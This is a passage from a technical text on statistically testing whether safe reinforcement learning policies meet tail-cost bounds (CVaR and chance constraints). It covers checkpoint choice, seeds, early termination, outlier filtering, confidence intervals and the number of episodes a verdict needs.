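A policy can be evaluated with sampled actions or with its mean action. On-policy algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian estimate their cost constraint from sampled actions, so evaluating with sampled actions tests the policy that was constrained. A deployed robot would more likely take the mean action, and without action noise, the layout is the main source of variation.

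Sampling actions with noise and taking the mean action give two different policies, and the tail of one's cost distribution does not bound the other's. A runner that stays just under its speed limit on average may cross it often when noise disturbs its movements. In a navigation task, noise might free a robot that the mean action would keep stuck inside a hazard. The evaluator should test the version that people will use and name it in the results. If it is unclear which one that is, running both on the same layouts requires only extra simulation.

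The evaluator also has to choose a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the policy from some point in training. Evaluators usually choose the final one. Under a Lagrangian method, the policy's cost can oscillate around the limit, and the final checkpoint may come from any phase of that oscillation. Liu and colleagues describe how the cost penalty shrinks once the policy is within budget, so that reward dominates training and can push the policy back over the limit. A result for the final checkpoint may therefore not hold for neighbouring checkpoints. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost biases the cost estimate downwards unless the evaluator then tests that checkpoint on new episodes.

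The return logged during training can differ greatly from the final policy's return. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's Ant runs, which adjusted its cost penalty during training, the log gave a return of 2,715 after 688,000 steps, but the final policy, taking mean actions, had a return of −628. The final policy's CVaR was 6.1, so it met the cost bound without performing the task. The two measurements used different checkpoints and different ways of choosing actions, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop.

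### Training logs and fresh episodes

Training software records the cost of episodes as the agent learns, and reporting those figures takes no extra work. But the policy changes throughout training, so an average over recent episodes covers several policies.

Wagner and colleagues average their metrics over the last 50 training episodes. Their agent, SB-TRPO, runs 20,000 steps between policy updates, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the 50 episodes come from at least three successive policies. None come from the policy produced by the last update, because each round of training collects episodes before updating the policy. Yet the paper's stated aim is the safety of the deployed policy, and it leaves safety during training out of scope.

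Mixing episodes from different policies can distort the tail of the cost distribution in either direction. Suppose 10 of the 50 episodes come from an early policy that has a cost of 200 in every episode, and the other 40 come from later policies that have zero cost. CVaR at α = 0.1 is the average of the worst five episodes, which is 200, although the latest policy is safe. If the last update made the policy worse, the log would contain no sign of it.

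Wagner and colleagues do report more than a mean. They include the share of episodes with zero cost, which they call the safety probability. If a fraction q of episodes has any cost at all, those episodes carry the whole cost and average E[C]/q each. For any tail level up to q, this gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{q}.$$

On the level 2 Point Goal task, SB-TRPO has a mean cost of 18 and a safety probability of 0.68, so the 32% of episodes with some cost average about 56. CVaR at α = 0.1 is at least that high, more than twice a budget of 25, even though the mean is within the budget. By the same calculation, CVaR is at least 53 on Car Goal, 48 on Car Push and 38 on Point Push. On Car Circle and on the Hopper and Swimmer velocity tasks, the mean cost is below 2.5, so CVaR must be within 25. These results combine the logged episodes of five training seeds, so they do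 not show whether any single saved policy meets the bound.

Training logs may lack the data needed to compute CVaR. Tetteh and Fleming could not reconstruct it for some of their archived runs because the OmniSafe logs did not include the cost of each episode. They kept training curves separate from their post-training tests and based their conclusions on the tests.

Liu and colleagues also ran 100 new episodes for each of five trained policies per method, and published the mean and standard deviation of the cost. On Walker2d, their soft actor-critic agent has a cost of 1.5 ± 3.1. If the deviation covers all 500 episodes, their CVaR is at most 10.8, the mean plus three standard deviations. On PointGoal1 the cost is 12.6 ± 16.7. By the same calculation, the CVaR could be as high as 63, so these figures don't show whether the agent meets the cost bound.

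Training episodes are the right ones to measure when the claim is about training. Vignola and colleagues require the policy used in every training episode to keep its expected cost within the limit, because their method is meant for learning on real systems, where violations during training cause harm. A percentile computed over training episodes describes the learning process and cannot replace a test of the final policy.

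### Layouts, seeds and independence

The formulas for sampling error assume that the n episode costs are independent draws from one distribution. This holds if the policy stays frozen and every reset draws a new starting state, including a new layout in the navigation tasks. Small oversights can break this assumption. For example, if the software scales observations using running averages and keeps updating them during evaluation, the policy changes slightly from one episode to the next.

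Reusing one environment seed for every reset is a more serious error. The robot then faces the same layout each time, so a deterministic policy produces the same cost in every episode, the standard deviation is zero, and CVaR equals the mean. If a navigation task shows a positive mean cost and a standard deviation of exactly zero, this error is almost certainly the cause.

Tetteh and Fleming reset evaluation episode i with seed 1000 + i, so every policy on a given task is tested on the same 100 layouts. For a single policy, a list of seeds chosen without looking at the results is as good as a random sample, and it lets others repeat the test exactly. Liu and colleagues do not fix the environment seeds, so each policy is tested on different layouts.

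A shared list pairs the comparisons. Let A_i and B_i be the costs of two policies on layout i, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ. The difference between their mean costs over n layouts has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar A - \bar B) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}.$$

The correlation ρ is zero if the policies run on separate layouts, but positive if they share layouts and the hard ones are hard for both, which makes the difference less noisy. If both standard deviations are 50, ρ is 0.6 and n = 100, sharing layouts reduces the standard error from 7.1 to 4.5. Matching that precision with separate layouts would take 250 episodes per policy. Pairing usually helps less with CVaR, because the ten worst layouts for one policy may not be the ten worst for the other.

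If the 100 layouts in the shared list happen to be easy, every policy looks safer than it is, and averaging over more training seeds does not remove the error. Three policies tested on the same 100 layouts produce 300 episode costs but sample only 100 layouts. Developers who tune an agent against one list should use a new list for the final test.

### Episodes that end early

An episode that ends early in a fall has less time to accumulate cost. A Hopper that falls after 20 steps meets a cost bound of 25, however fast it was moving.

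Low cost is a warning sign when return is also low. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian's policies have an average CVaR of 15 and a return of 171, compared with a return of 2,656 for OQ-SAC. The robots may have fallen early or moved slowly, and episode lengths would help to distinguish these cases. It is better to report the median length and the share of episodes that ended before the time limit alongside the total cost than to divide each cost by the episode's length, because the bound applies to whole episodes.

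When copies of the environment run in parallel, short episodes can make up too large a share of the sample. This happens if the evaluator restarts each copy as soon as its episode ends and stops after, say, the first 100 completed episodes, because short episodes finish first. Running a fixed list of seeds to the end avoids this.

Some agents train in an environment that cuts episodes short. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists two, PPOEarlyTerminated and TRPOEarlyTerminated. Both use the early-terminated MDP that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which an episode ends once the agent breaks its cost constraint. If each step costs at most 1 and the environment stops an episode when the running total reaches 25, no episode can cost more than 25, so the mean, VaR and CVaR all meet a budget of 25 automatically. If such an agent has a mean cost of exactly 25, every episode reached the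 stop, and the figure doesn't show what the policy would have done next.

In OmniSafe, a component called an adapter sits between the environment and the agent, and Ji and colleagues describe swapping it to change the problem the agent faces. An evaluator should check that no such training adapter is active during the test and let every episode run to its normal end, unless it is stopped by a cut-off that will also operate in deployment, such as an emergency stop. That cut-off is part of the system under test, and the evaluator should report the share of episodes it stops alongside the cost.

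### Outlier filters

OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares the costs of several algorithms over 10 million training steps on four tasks. It judges them partly by their "Extremes", which it defines as the maximum constraint violation. But the captions of both its figures state that the plots leave out data points over three standard deviations, so the largest plotted values are only the largest left after this exclusion.

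This filter is especially damaging to a tail at α = 0.1. Suppose that a fraction p of episodes costs x and the rest cost nothing. The mean is px and the standard deviation is x√(p(1 − p)), so the filter removes the costly episodes when

$$x - px > 3x\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < 0.1.$$

Because x cancels out, the filter removes any group of equally costly episodes that makes up less than a tenth of the total, whether each one costs 30 or 1,000. If 94 of 100 episodes cost 0 and six cost 190, filtering reduces the CVaR from 114 to 0. The two-hazard policy on PointGoal1 has a similar pattern of costs.

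Evaluators should not filter the data for a tail estimate, because the extreme episodes are the data of interest. Filtering can make a plot easier to read without altering the underlying logs. An evaluator can legitimately discard an episode if the simulator crashes, but should define a crash in advance by a test that does not involve the cost, and report how many episodes it removed.

### Choosing the tail level

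The tail level α determines how much low-cost episodes can dilute the rare high-cost ones. An event that occurs in a fraction p of episodes and has cost x contributes px/α to CVaR when p is at most α. The table shows the effect for a policy with 98 episodes of cost 0 and two of cost 500.

| Tail level α | Episodes averaged | CVaR | Within a budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 100 | 10 | yes |
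| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | yes |
| 0.25 | 25 | 40 | no |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | no |
| 0.02 | 2 | 500 | no |

At α = 0.5, one of the two levels in the ORAC evaluation, every policy with a mean cost of 12.5 or less passes a budget of 25. This level averages the worse half of the episodes, so a policy that fails catastrophically in one episode out of fifty can still pass. A larger α gives a steadier estimate because it averages more of the episodes, but a very small α needs many more episodes.

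An evaluator who chooses α after seeing the costs can often determine the verdict. CVaR rises from the mean to the maximum as α falls from 1 towards 0, so if the mean is within budget and the highest-cost episode is not, some level separates passing from failing. For the policy in the table, that level is 0.4. The evaluator can also often determine the verdict by choosing the budget, or by choosing between a chance constraint and a CVaR bound, after seeing the costs. The test level does not have to match the training level, so OQ-SAC, which uses 0.25 in training, can be tested at 0.1.

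### A protocol to write down before testing

1. State the bound: chance constraint or CVaR, the budget d and the tail level α.
2. Name the checkpoint, normally the final one, and say whether the policy samples its actions or takes the mean. Freeze the network and any observation scaling.
3. Record the version of the benchmark, the task and the time limit. Remove any training adapter that changes rewards, costs or episode endings.
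4. Fix the number of episodes and list one environment seed for each. Use seeds that played no part in training or tuning, and the same list for every policy in a comparison.
5. Run every listed episode until it terminates or reaches the time limit, and add up its undiscounted cost.
6. Save each episode's seed, cost, return, length and reason for ending. Keep them all, apart from crashes under the rule set in advance.
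7. Before computing any statistic, check that the number of saved episodes matches the list, that costs vary between layouts and that they do not pile up at a cap such as 25 or 100.

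## Computing the tail statistic and its sampling error

Evaluating a policy for n episodes gives n costs, and computing VaR and CVaR from them takes a few lines of code. Judging the sampling error is harder, because another 100 episodes of the same policy would give a different CVaR, and the difference is often larger than the gap between the policy's CVaR and its budget.

### From sorted costs to an estimate

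Sort the costs from lowest to highest and call them C₍₁₎ ≤ C₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ C₍ₙ₎. The VaR estimate is one of these sorted values, or order statistics:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{VaR}}_\alpha = C_{(\lceil (1-\alpha)n\rceil)},$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, it is the 90th lowest cost, which is also the 11th highest. Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, use the same rule, with the level written as a confidence level.

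The CVaR estimate averages the αn highest costs. If αn is not whole, let m be its whole part and r the remaining fraction. The m highest costs then count fully and the next one counts with weight r:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\Big(\sum_{i=n-m+1}^{n} C_{(i)} + r\,C_{(n-m)}\Big).$$

With 100 episodes, r is zero and the estimate is the average of the ten highest costs, as in Tetteh and Fleming. With 25 episodes, αn is 2.5. If the three highest costs are 90, 60 and 20, the estimate is (90 + 60 + 0.5 × 20)/2.5 = 64. Rounding down to two episodes would give 75, and rounding up to three would give 57.

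The same number comes from the Rockafellar–Uryasev form, with the sample average in place of the expectation:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\ \hat g(\eta), \qquad \hat g(\eta) = \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(C_i-\eta)^+.$$

*Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2024), a paper on planning for agents that cannot observe their full state, defines the estimate this way. The estimated VaR always attains the minimum, so code can substitute it for η without searching.

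By default, NumPy computes percentiles by interpolating between neighbouring sorted values. If 90 episodes cost 0 and 10 cost 300, its 90th percentile is 30, although the VaR estimate is 0, so a policy that meets the chance constraint at a budget of 25 would appear to violate it. Counting the episodes that cost more than d and comparing the count with αn avoids this problem. Floating-point arithmetic can also cause an error, because 0.07 × 100 comes out slightly above 7 and code that rounds it up will average eight episodes instead of seven.

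### Ties, zeros and gaps

Ties do not affect the sorted estimate, because swapping equal costs leaves the tail average unchanged. But they cause errors in code that selects episodes by comparing each cost with VaR, as explained with the definition of CVaR.

Many policies incur cost in so few episodes that some of the worst tenth have zero cost. If no more than αn episodes have any cost, the VaR estimate is 0 and the CVaR estimate is the total cost of all episodes divided by αn, which equals the sample mean divided by α. The sampling error of the CVaR estimate is then the sampling error of the mean divided by α, or ten times as large at α = 0.1.

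Gaps between clusters of costs are more troublesome. For example, the earlier policy, whose episodes cost 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, has a true VaR of 0 and a true CVaR of 100. In 100 episodes, the number of costly ones varies around 10. The VaR estimate is 0 if ten or fewer episodes are costly, which happens 58% of the time, and 100 otherwise. The CVaR estimate is 100 if ten or more are costly, and drops by 10 for each costly episode short of ten, so it is never too high and averages 88.

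Real costs seldom take exactly two values, but a policy with separate low-cost and high-cost clusters, like the one Tetteh and Fleming found on HalfCheetah, can come close. Comparing the sorted costs on either side of the cut can reveal this. If C₍₉₀₎ is 3 and C₍₉₁₎ is 180, the VaR estimate is unstable and the error formulas below are unreliable.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

For any fixed η, the sample objective ĝ(η) is an ordinary average, so its expected value is the true objective g(η). The CVaR estimate, however, uses whichever η makes ĝ smallest in that particular sample. The average of many minima cannot exceed the minimum of the averages, so

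$$\mathbb{E}\big[\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\min_\eta \hat g(\eta)\big] \ \le\ \min_\eta \mathbb{E}\big[\hat g(\eta)\big] = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

On average, the estimate therefore makes a policy look safer than it is, whatever the cost distribution. When costs have a smooth density f near VaR, the shortfall is approximately (1 − α)/(2n f(VaR)), so it shrinks in proportion to 1/n and is larger when few episodes have costs close to VaR.

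An invented policy shows the size of the effect. About 35% of its episodes cost nothing, and the costs of the rest follow an exponential distribution with mean 8, which simplifies by treating costs as continuous. At α = 0.1, its VaR is 15. An exponential distribution has the same average excess above any level, so the worst tenth of episodes exceed 15 by 8 on average, and CVaR is 23. The policy meets a CVaR bound of 25, and its mean cost is only 5.2. The table gives the exact average and standard deviation of the CVaR estimate for this policy, and the standard deviation from a large-sample formula derived below.

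| Episodes | Tail episodes | Average estimate (true value 23) | Standard deviation | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 21.4 | 7.4 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 22.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 23.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At 100 episodes, the bias is about a tenth of the standard deviation. At 10 episodes, where the estimate is the highest cost, the bias alone is large enough to matter. A similar policy with a VaR of 15 and a mean excess of 12 has a CVaR of 27, which violates the bound, but its estimate from 10 episodes would average 22.5.

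The bias can be larger when the distribution is irregular near VaR. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (another name for CVaR), simulated two such cases. In the first, the density jumps at the quantile, and the bias at 100 observations was about a tenth of the standard deviation, as in the invented policy. In the second, the density falls to zero at the quantile, and the bias was about a third of the standard deviation. Both biases made the tail look milder than it was. Smoothing the data in the first case increased the bias without reducing the spread.

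An evaluator can remove this optimism by choosing η from one batch of episodes and computing ĝ(η) on an additional batch. The result is an ordinary average whose expected value is at or above the true CVaR, so any bias is conservative.

### The sampling error of CVaR

The large-sample variance follows from the same formula. Suppose first that we know the true VaR and set η equal to it. The estimate is then a constant plus the average of n independent terms (C − VaR)⁺, divided by α. Let e = CVaR − VaR be the average excess of the tail episodes over VaR, and let v be the variance of cost within the tail. A fraction α of the terms are excesses with mean e and variance v, and the rest are zero, so

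$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\mathrm{VaR})^+\big]=\alpha e, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big[(C-\mathrm{VaR})^+\big]=\alpha(v+e^2)-\alpha^2e^2=\alpha\big(v+(1-\alpha)e^2\big).$$

Dividing by α²n gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{v+(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}.$$

In practice we have to estimate VaR from the same episodes, which changes the variance very little because g is flat at its minimum. For the invented policy, g(15) is 23, and moving η by 3 in either direction raises g by only 0.5 or 0.6. Tangri and Calliess make this argument for policies with no cluster of episodes costing exactly VaR. Zwingmann and Holzmann prove that the formula holds under the weak conditions that the distribution is continuous and strictly increasing at VaR and the tail has a finite variance. Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*,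 developed a simple large-sample formula for insurers, who call CVaR the conditional tail expectation.

The first term, v/(αn), is the variance of an average of αn tail costs. The second reflects uncertainty about where the tail begins. In 100 episodes, about 10, give or take 3, fall in the policy's worst tenth, so the ten highest costs sometimes include episodes from outside that tenth and sometimes omit episodes within it.

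A common shortcut divides the standard deviation of the ten highest costs by √10, which drops the second term. For the invented policy, this gives a standard error of 2.5 instead of 3.5. The shortcut treats VaR as known, and *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) warns that doing so understates the error of the CVaR estimate.

Knowing the true VaR does not necessarily reduce the error, though. Zwingmann and Holzmann consider an estimator that sums every cost beyond the true VaR and divides by αn. For the invented policy, its standard error would be 7.3, about twice that of the usual estimator, because each extra episode above 15 adds its whole cost to the sum, not just its excess over 15.

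The sampling error of VaR is larger when fewer episodes have costs near VaR. If the cost density f is smooth, the standard error is √(α(1 − α)/n)/f(VaR), which is 2.4 for the invented policy at 100 episodes. In Zwingmann and Holzmann's second case, a million times as many observations reduce the error of the quantile only tenfold, while the error of CVaR still shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n.

Tangri and Calliess divide the variance by the squared distance between CVaR and the budget, and call the result the relative variance. Multiplying their exact expression for it by that squared distance gives the formula above. They show that the relative variance grows like 1/(αN) as the tail level α falls, where N is the number of episodes, because only about αN episodes fall in the tail. For the invented policy at 100 episodes, the relative variance is 12.2/2² ≈ 3, so the standard error is larger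 than the distance between CVaR and the budget. If α drops from 0.1 to 0.02 and the tail keeps its exponential shape, the standard error rises from 3.5 to 8.0.

This growth rate assumes that the spread of the tail does not shrink as α falls. Tangri and Calliess give the counterexample of costs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, where the worst episodes all cost nearly 1 and the error in CVaR falls as α does. The same would happen with a simulated policy whose worst episodes all reach the maximum possible cost.

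### How often a policy near the budget gets the wrong result

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 episodes and compares the CVaR estimate with a budget of 25. The first invented policy, with a CVaR of 23, should pass. Its exponential tail has e = 8 and v = 64, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{64+0.9\times 64}{10}}\approx 3.5.$$

The budget of 25 is 2 above the true value of 23, or 0.57 standard errors. If the estimate is normally distributed around the true value, it exceeds the budget in about 28% of evaluations. The second policy, with a mean excess of 12 and a CVaR of 27, should fail. Its standard error is 5.2, so under the same assumption it passes in about 35% of evaluations.

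The normal approximation ignores the estimate's downward bias and skewness. Accounting for both, using the tail's exponential shape, changes the figures to about 24% and 41%. The bias reduces wrongful failures but increases wrongful passes, which are the more dangerous error for a safety test. At 1,000 episodes, the two rates fall to about 4% and 12%.

Some published results are this close. Tetteh and Fleming count the Walker2d policy as unsafe, but its CVaR of 28.3 is only 3.3 above the budget. If the tail is roughly exponential and its ten episodes exceed VaR by more than about 5 on average, that gap is less than 1.645 standard errors, the usual threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The data would then be insufficient to show whether the policy meets the budget. Tetteh and Fleming list the reliance on ten tail episodes per policy as a limitation.

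### Three approximate confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range computed from the data that should contain the true value in a stated share of repeated evaluations. To claim that a policy meets its bound, an evaluator needs only the upper end of the interval. The three methods below rely on approximations that improve as the number of tail episodes grows. The examples use an invented sample of 100 episodes at α = 0.1. Its ten highest costs are 16, 16, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 26, 31 and 42, and the next two are both 15. The VaR estimate is 15 and the CVaR estimate is 23.

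**Normal interval.** This uses the variance formula, with estimates in place of the true values.

1. Subtract the VaR estimate from every episode's cost and replace negative results with zero. In the sample, ten values are positive, from 1 to 27, and 90 are zero.
2. Take the standard deviation of all n values and divide it by α√n. Here that gives a standard error of 3.46.
3. For a 95% interval, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives 16.2 to 29.8. For a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, add 1.645 standard errors, which gives 28.7.

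The estimate of 23 is within a budget of 25, but its upper bound exceeds 25, so this sample does not establish that the policy meets the budget.

The percentile bootstrap uses resampling instead of the formula. It treats the observed costs as if they were the policy's whole cost distribution, draws samples from them, and measures how much the estimate varies between samples.

1. Draw n costs at random from the n observed costs, with replacement, so that some episodes appear several times and others not at all.
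2. Compute CVaR from the resample by the same rule as before.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting values as a 95% interval, or the 95th percentile as a one-sided upper bound.

The interval can be asymmetric, which suits a skewed tail. Zwingmann and Holzmann report simulations indicating that this kind of resampling is valid for CVaR in large samples, even when the density at VaR is irregular. They also cite a result that the resampling can fail for VaR itself when the density is irregular there.

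The **bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap** uses the same resamples as the percentile bootstrap but takes its interval endpoints from different percentiles, to adjust for bias and for a standard error that changes with the true value.

1. Find the fraction of resampled estimates that lie below the original estimate, and convert it to a normal score z₀. If the fraction is 0.5, z₀ is 0. If it is 0.55, z₀ is 0.126.
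2. Leave out each episode in turn and recompute CVaR from the remaining n − 1. The skewness of these values gives a number a, called the acceleration. Here αn becomes 9.9, so the fractional weight is needed even though the original sample had a whole number of tail episodes.
3. For each end of the interval, with z = −1.96 or 1.96, take the percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right),$$

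where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

In the sample, a is about 0.095. If 55% of the resampled estimates were below 23, the interval would run from the 7.5th to the 99.7th percentile instead of the 2.5th to the 97.5th. Both ends move up, which counteracts the downward bias. The upper end depends on the largest 0.3% of the resampled estimates, so 10,000 resamples is a sensible minimum.

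All three methods measure the uncertainty from running a finite number of episodes with one frozen policy, not the variation between policies trained with different seeds.

### Why ten tail episodes give too little coverage

With ten tail episodes, a nominal 95% interval usually has coverage below 95%, meaning that it contains the true CVaR in fewer than 95% of repeated evaluations. Most of the misses are on the dangerous side, with the whole interval below the true CVaR.

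One cause is that the estimate and its standard error tend to be too low together. If the episode with cost 42 in the invented sample had cost 0 instead, the CVaR estimate would fall from 23 to 20.3 and its standard error from 3.46 to 2.22. The one-sided upper bound would drop from 28.7 to 24.0, which is within the budget. Whether the test certifies the policy therefore depends on a single episode, and samples without such an episode have the narrowest intervals.

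For the invented policy with a CVaR of 23, the one-sided 95% normal upper bound falls below the true value in about 14% of evaluations at 100 episodes and 7% or 8% at 1,000 episodes, instead of the intended 5%. The policy's exponential tail is fairly mild, and heavier tails would make the bound fail more often.

The bootstrap has the same weakness because it can only reuse observed costs. In the invented sample, no resample can contain a cost above 42, and about 37% of resamples leave out the episode with cost 42. The original estimate is already too low on average, and the resampled estimates are lower still on average, by the same argument about minima. The bias-corrected bootstrap can adjust for this second bias, but the sample contains no information about episodes with higher costs than those observed.

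The intervals can collapse entirely when failures are rarer and more severe. The earlier policy, in which 2% of episodes cost 500 and the rest cost nothing, has a CVaR of 100 at α = 0.1. In 13% of evaluations, none of the 100 episodes is costly, so the estimate and its standard error are both 0, every resample is all zeros, and all three intervals shrink to the single value 0. Their coverage therefore cannot exceed 87%, and each of these misses certifies an unsafe policy as safe.

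A gap in the costs can also distort the standard error. For the policy that costs 100 with probability 0.1, a sample with exactly ten costly episodes has a VaR estimate of 0 and a standard error of 30. With eleven costly episodes, the VaR estimate is 100 and no episode exceeds it, so the standard error is 0.

Published simulation studies of coverage come mostly from finance, where the data are series of returns instead of independent episodes. *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Expected Shortfall* (2018) simulated returns whose volatility changes over time and built bootstrap intervals for the CVaR of the next return. At a 1% tail level with 500 observations, or about five in the tail, average coverage was 15 to 20 percentage points below the nominal level. The study compared three ways of turning the resamples into an interval and found no clear reason to prefer one. CVaR intervals needed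 larger samples than VaR intervals to get close to nominal coverage.

The choice of interval mattered more for VaR. In *A Residual Bootstrap for Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018), two of three bootstrap intervals for VaR at a 5% tail level had average coverage fairly close to the nominal 95%, and the third did worse. These simulations include error from fitting a volatility model, which is absent when evaluating a frozen policy, so their exact figures do not carry over, but the shortage of tail observations does.

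An evaluator can get better intervals by assuming a shape for the tail. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) fits an extreme-value distribution to the costs above a threshold and reports good coverage at reasonable sample sizes, with the clearest gains for heavy-tailed data. Without such an assumption, an evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage from 100 episodes has to use exact or distribution-free bounds, which are wider.

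## How many episodes a verdict needs

The approximate intervals for CVaR fail most often when few episodes fall in the tail. The chance constraint does not have this problem, because the number of episodes that exceed the budget follows a binomial distribution exactly at any sample size. The CVaR bound is harder to establish because it depends on how costly the worst episodes are, including any that the evaluator has not seen.

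### Counting violations

If a policy's true violation probability is p, the chance that n independent episodes all stay within budget is (1 − p)ⁿ. For any policy that breaks the chance constraint, this is below (1 − α)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants to pass such a policy at most 5% of the time therefore needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

For α = 0.1 the right-hand side is 28.4, so 29 violation-free episodes establish the constraint at 95% confidence. The number needed rises to 59 for α = 0.05, 149 for 0.02 and 299 for 0.01, or roughly 3/α.

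Most policies have some violations, and the Clopper–Pearson bound covers that case. After k violations in n episodes, the upper confidence bound on the violation probability is the largest p that would still produce k or fewer violations at least 5% of the time:

$$\bar p = \max\Big\{p:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}\ \ge\ 0.05\Big\}.$$

The policy satisfies the constraint, at 95% confidence, if p̄ ≤ α. The bound p̄ equals the 95th percentile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) derives the same bound for any loss that takes only the values 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest number of episodes needed to show that the policy satisfies the constraint for each number of violations.

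| Violations | α = 0.1 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 386 | 773 |
| 4 | 89 | 181 | 456 | 913 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of reinforcement learning policies, applies this bound to the Ant velocity task. It uses 90% confidence instead of 95%, so it needs fewer episodes for a 5% violation rate: 45 with no violations, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

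With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, a policy passes at 95% confidence only if at most four episodes exceed the budget. A policy with a true violation rate of 10% has four or fewer violations in 2.4% of evaluations and five or fewer in 5.8%, so allowing five would exceed the 5% limit on false passes. The 95% upper bound on the violation probability is 8.9% after four violations and 10.2% after five.

The same calculation in the other direction gives the number of violations needed to conclude that a policy breaks the chance constraint. A policy with a true violation rate of 10% has 16 or more violations in 4.0% of evaluations and 15 or more in 7.3%, so the evaluator needs at least 16. With five to 15 violations, the verdict is undecided. The two-hazard policy on PointGoal1 had six violations in 100 episodes, which puts the upper bound on its true rate at 11.5%, so its apparent compliance with the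 constraint could be luck.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) builds a similar rule into a training algorithm. The algorithm accepts a policy only if the upper confidence bound on each violation probability is within its limit, and otherwise returns "UNRESOLVED".

A simpler formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds a fixed margin to the observed violation rate. At 95% confidence the margin is √(ln 20/(2n)), which is 12.2 percentage points at 100 episodes. Even 100 episodes without a violation would therefore be too few to establish α = 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality requires 150 violation-free episodes, while the exact bound requires 29. The margin is wide because it allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have, which occurs at a rate of 50%. The exact bound requires no extra computation, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's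 inequality for a single violation probability.

### The same test as a bound on VaR

Since the chance constraint is equivalent to VaR ≤ d, the evaluator can also state the result in units of cost. If at most four of 100 episodes may exceed the budget d, the test passes exactly when the fifth-highest cost is at most d. That cost is an upper confidence bound on VaR at α = 0.1. It falls below VaR only if four or fewer of the 100 episodes cost VaR or more, which happens at most 2.4% of the time because each episode has at least a 10% chance of costing that much.

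*Quantile Risk Control* (2022) describes the standard distribution-free approach as choosing the smallest order statistic that lies above the quantile with the required confidence. At α = 0.1, even the highest observed cost does not meet this requirement with fewer than 29 episodes.

In the invented sample of 100 episodes used for the CVaR intervals, the five highest costs are 42, 31, 26, 23 and 21. The upper bound on VaR is therefore 21, which is within a budget of 25, so the sample establishes the chance constraint. It does not establish the CVaR bound, because the normal upper bound on CVaR is 28.7.

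The order-statistic bound can stay far above the true VaR if the costs have a gap at the quantile. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a variable that equals 1 or 2 with equal probability. Its median is 1, but any sound upper bound on the median stays at 2 however much data the evaluator collects. Similarly, no number of episodes will reliably show that the VaR is 0 for the earlier policy that costs 100 in a tenth of its episodes and nothing otherwise.

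### The chance that a compliant policy passes

The test limits wrongful passes to 5%, but it can fail many policies that do meet the constraint. Its power is the chance that it passes a particular compliant policy. With 100 episodes, α = 0.1 and at most four violations allowed, the power depends heavily on the true violation rate:

- 2%: the policy passes 95% of the time.
- 3%: 82%.
- 5%: 44%.
- 8%: 9%.

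A policy whose true violation rate is half the allowed rate is thus more likely to end up undecided than to pass. Passing is even less likely with the smallest sample sizes. With 29 episodes and no violations allowed, a policy with a 5% violation rate passes only 23% of the time, and one with a 1% rate passes 75% of the time.

To reach 80% power for a policy with a true violation rate of 5%, the evaluator needs 179 episodes and may accept up to 11 violations, for an actual power of 81%. A policy with a true rate of 8% needs about 1,300 episodes, because the number grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true rate and α.

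At a true rate of exactly 10%, the policy meets the constraint, but no sample size makes it likely to pass. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that, for probabilistic requirements in general, a policy exactly at the threshold leaves no margin between the confidence bound and the threshold. Developers therefore have a reason to train toward a stricter limit than the one they will test. The chance-constrained algorithm described above tightens its training limit to leave room for optimization and validation error.

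### Why CVaR depends on episodes nobody has seen

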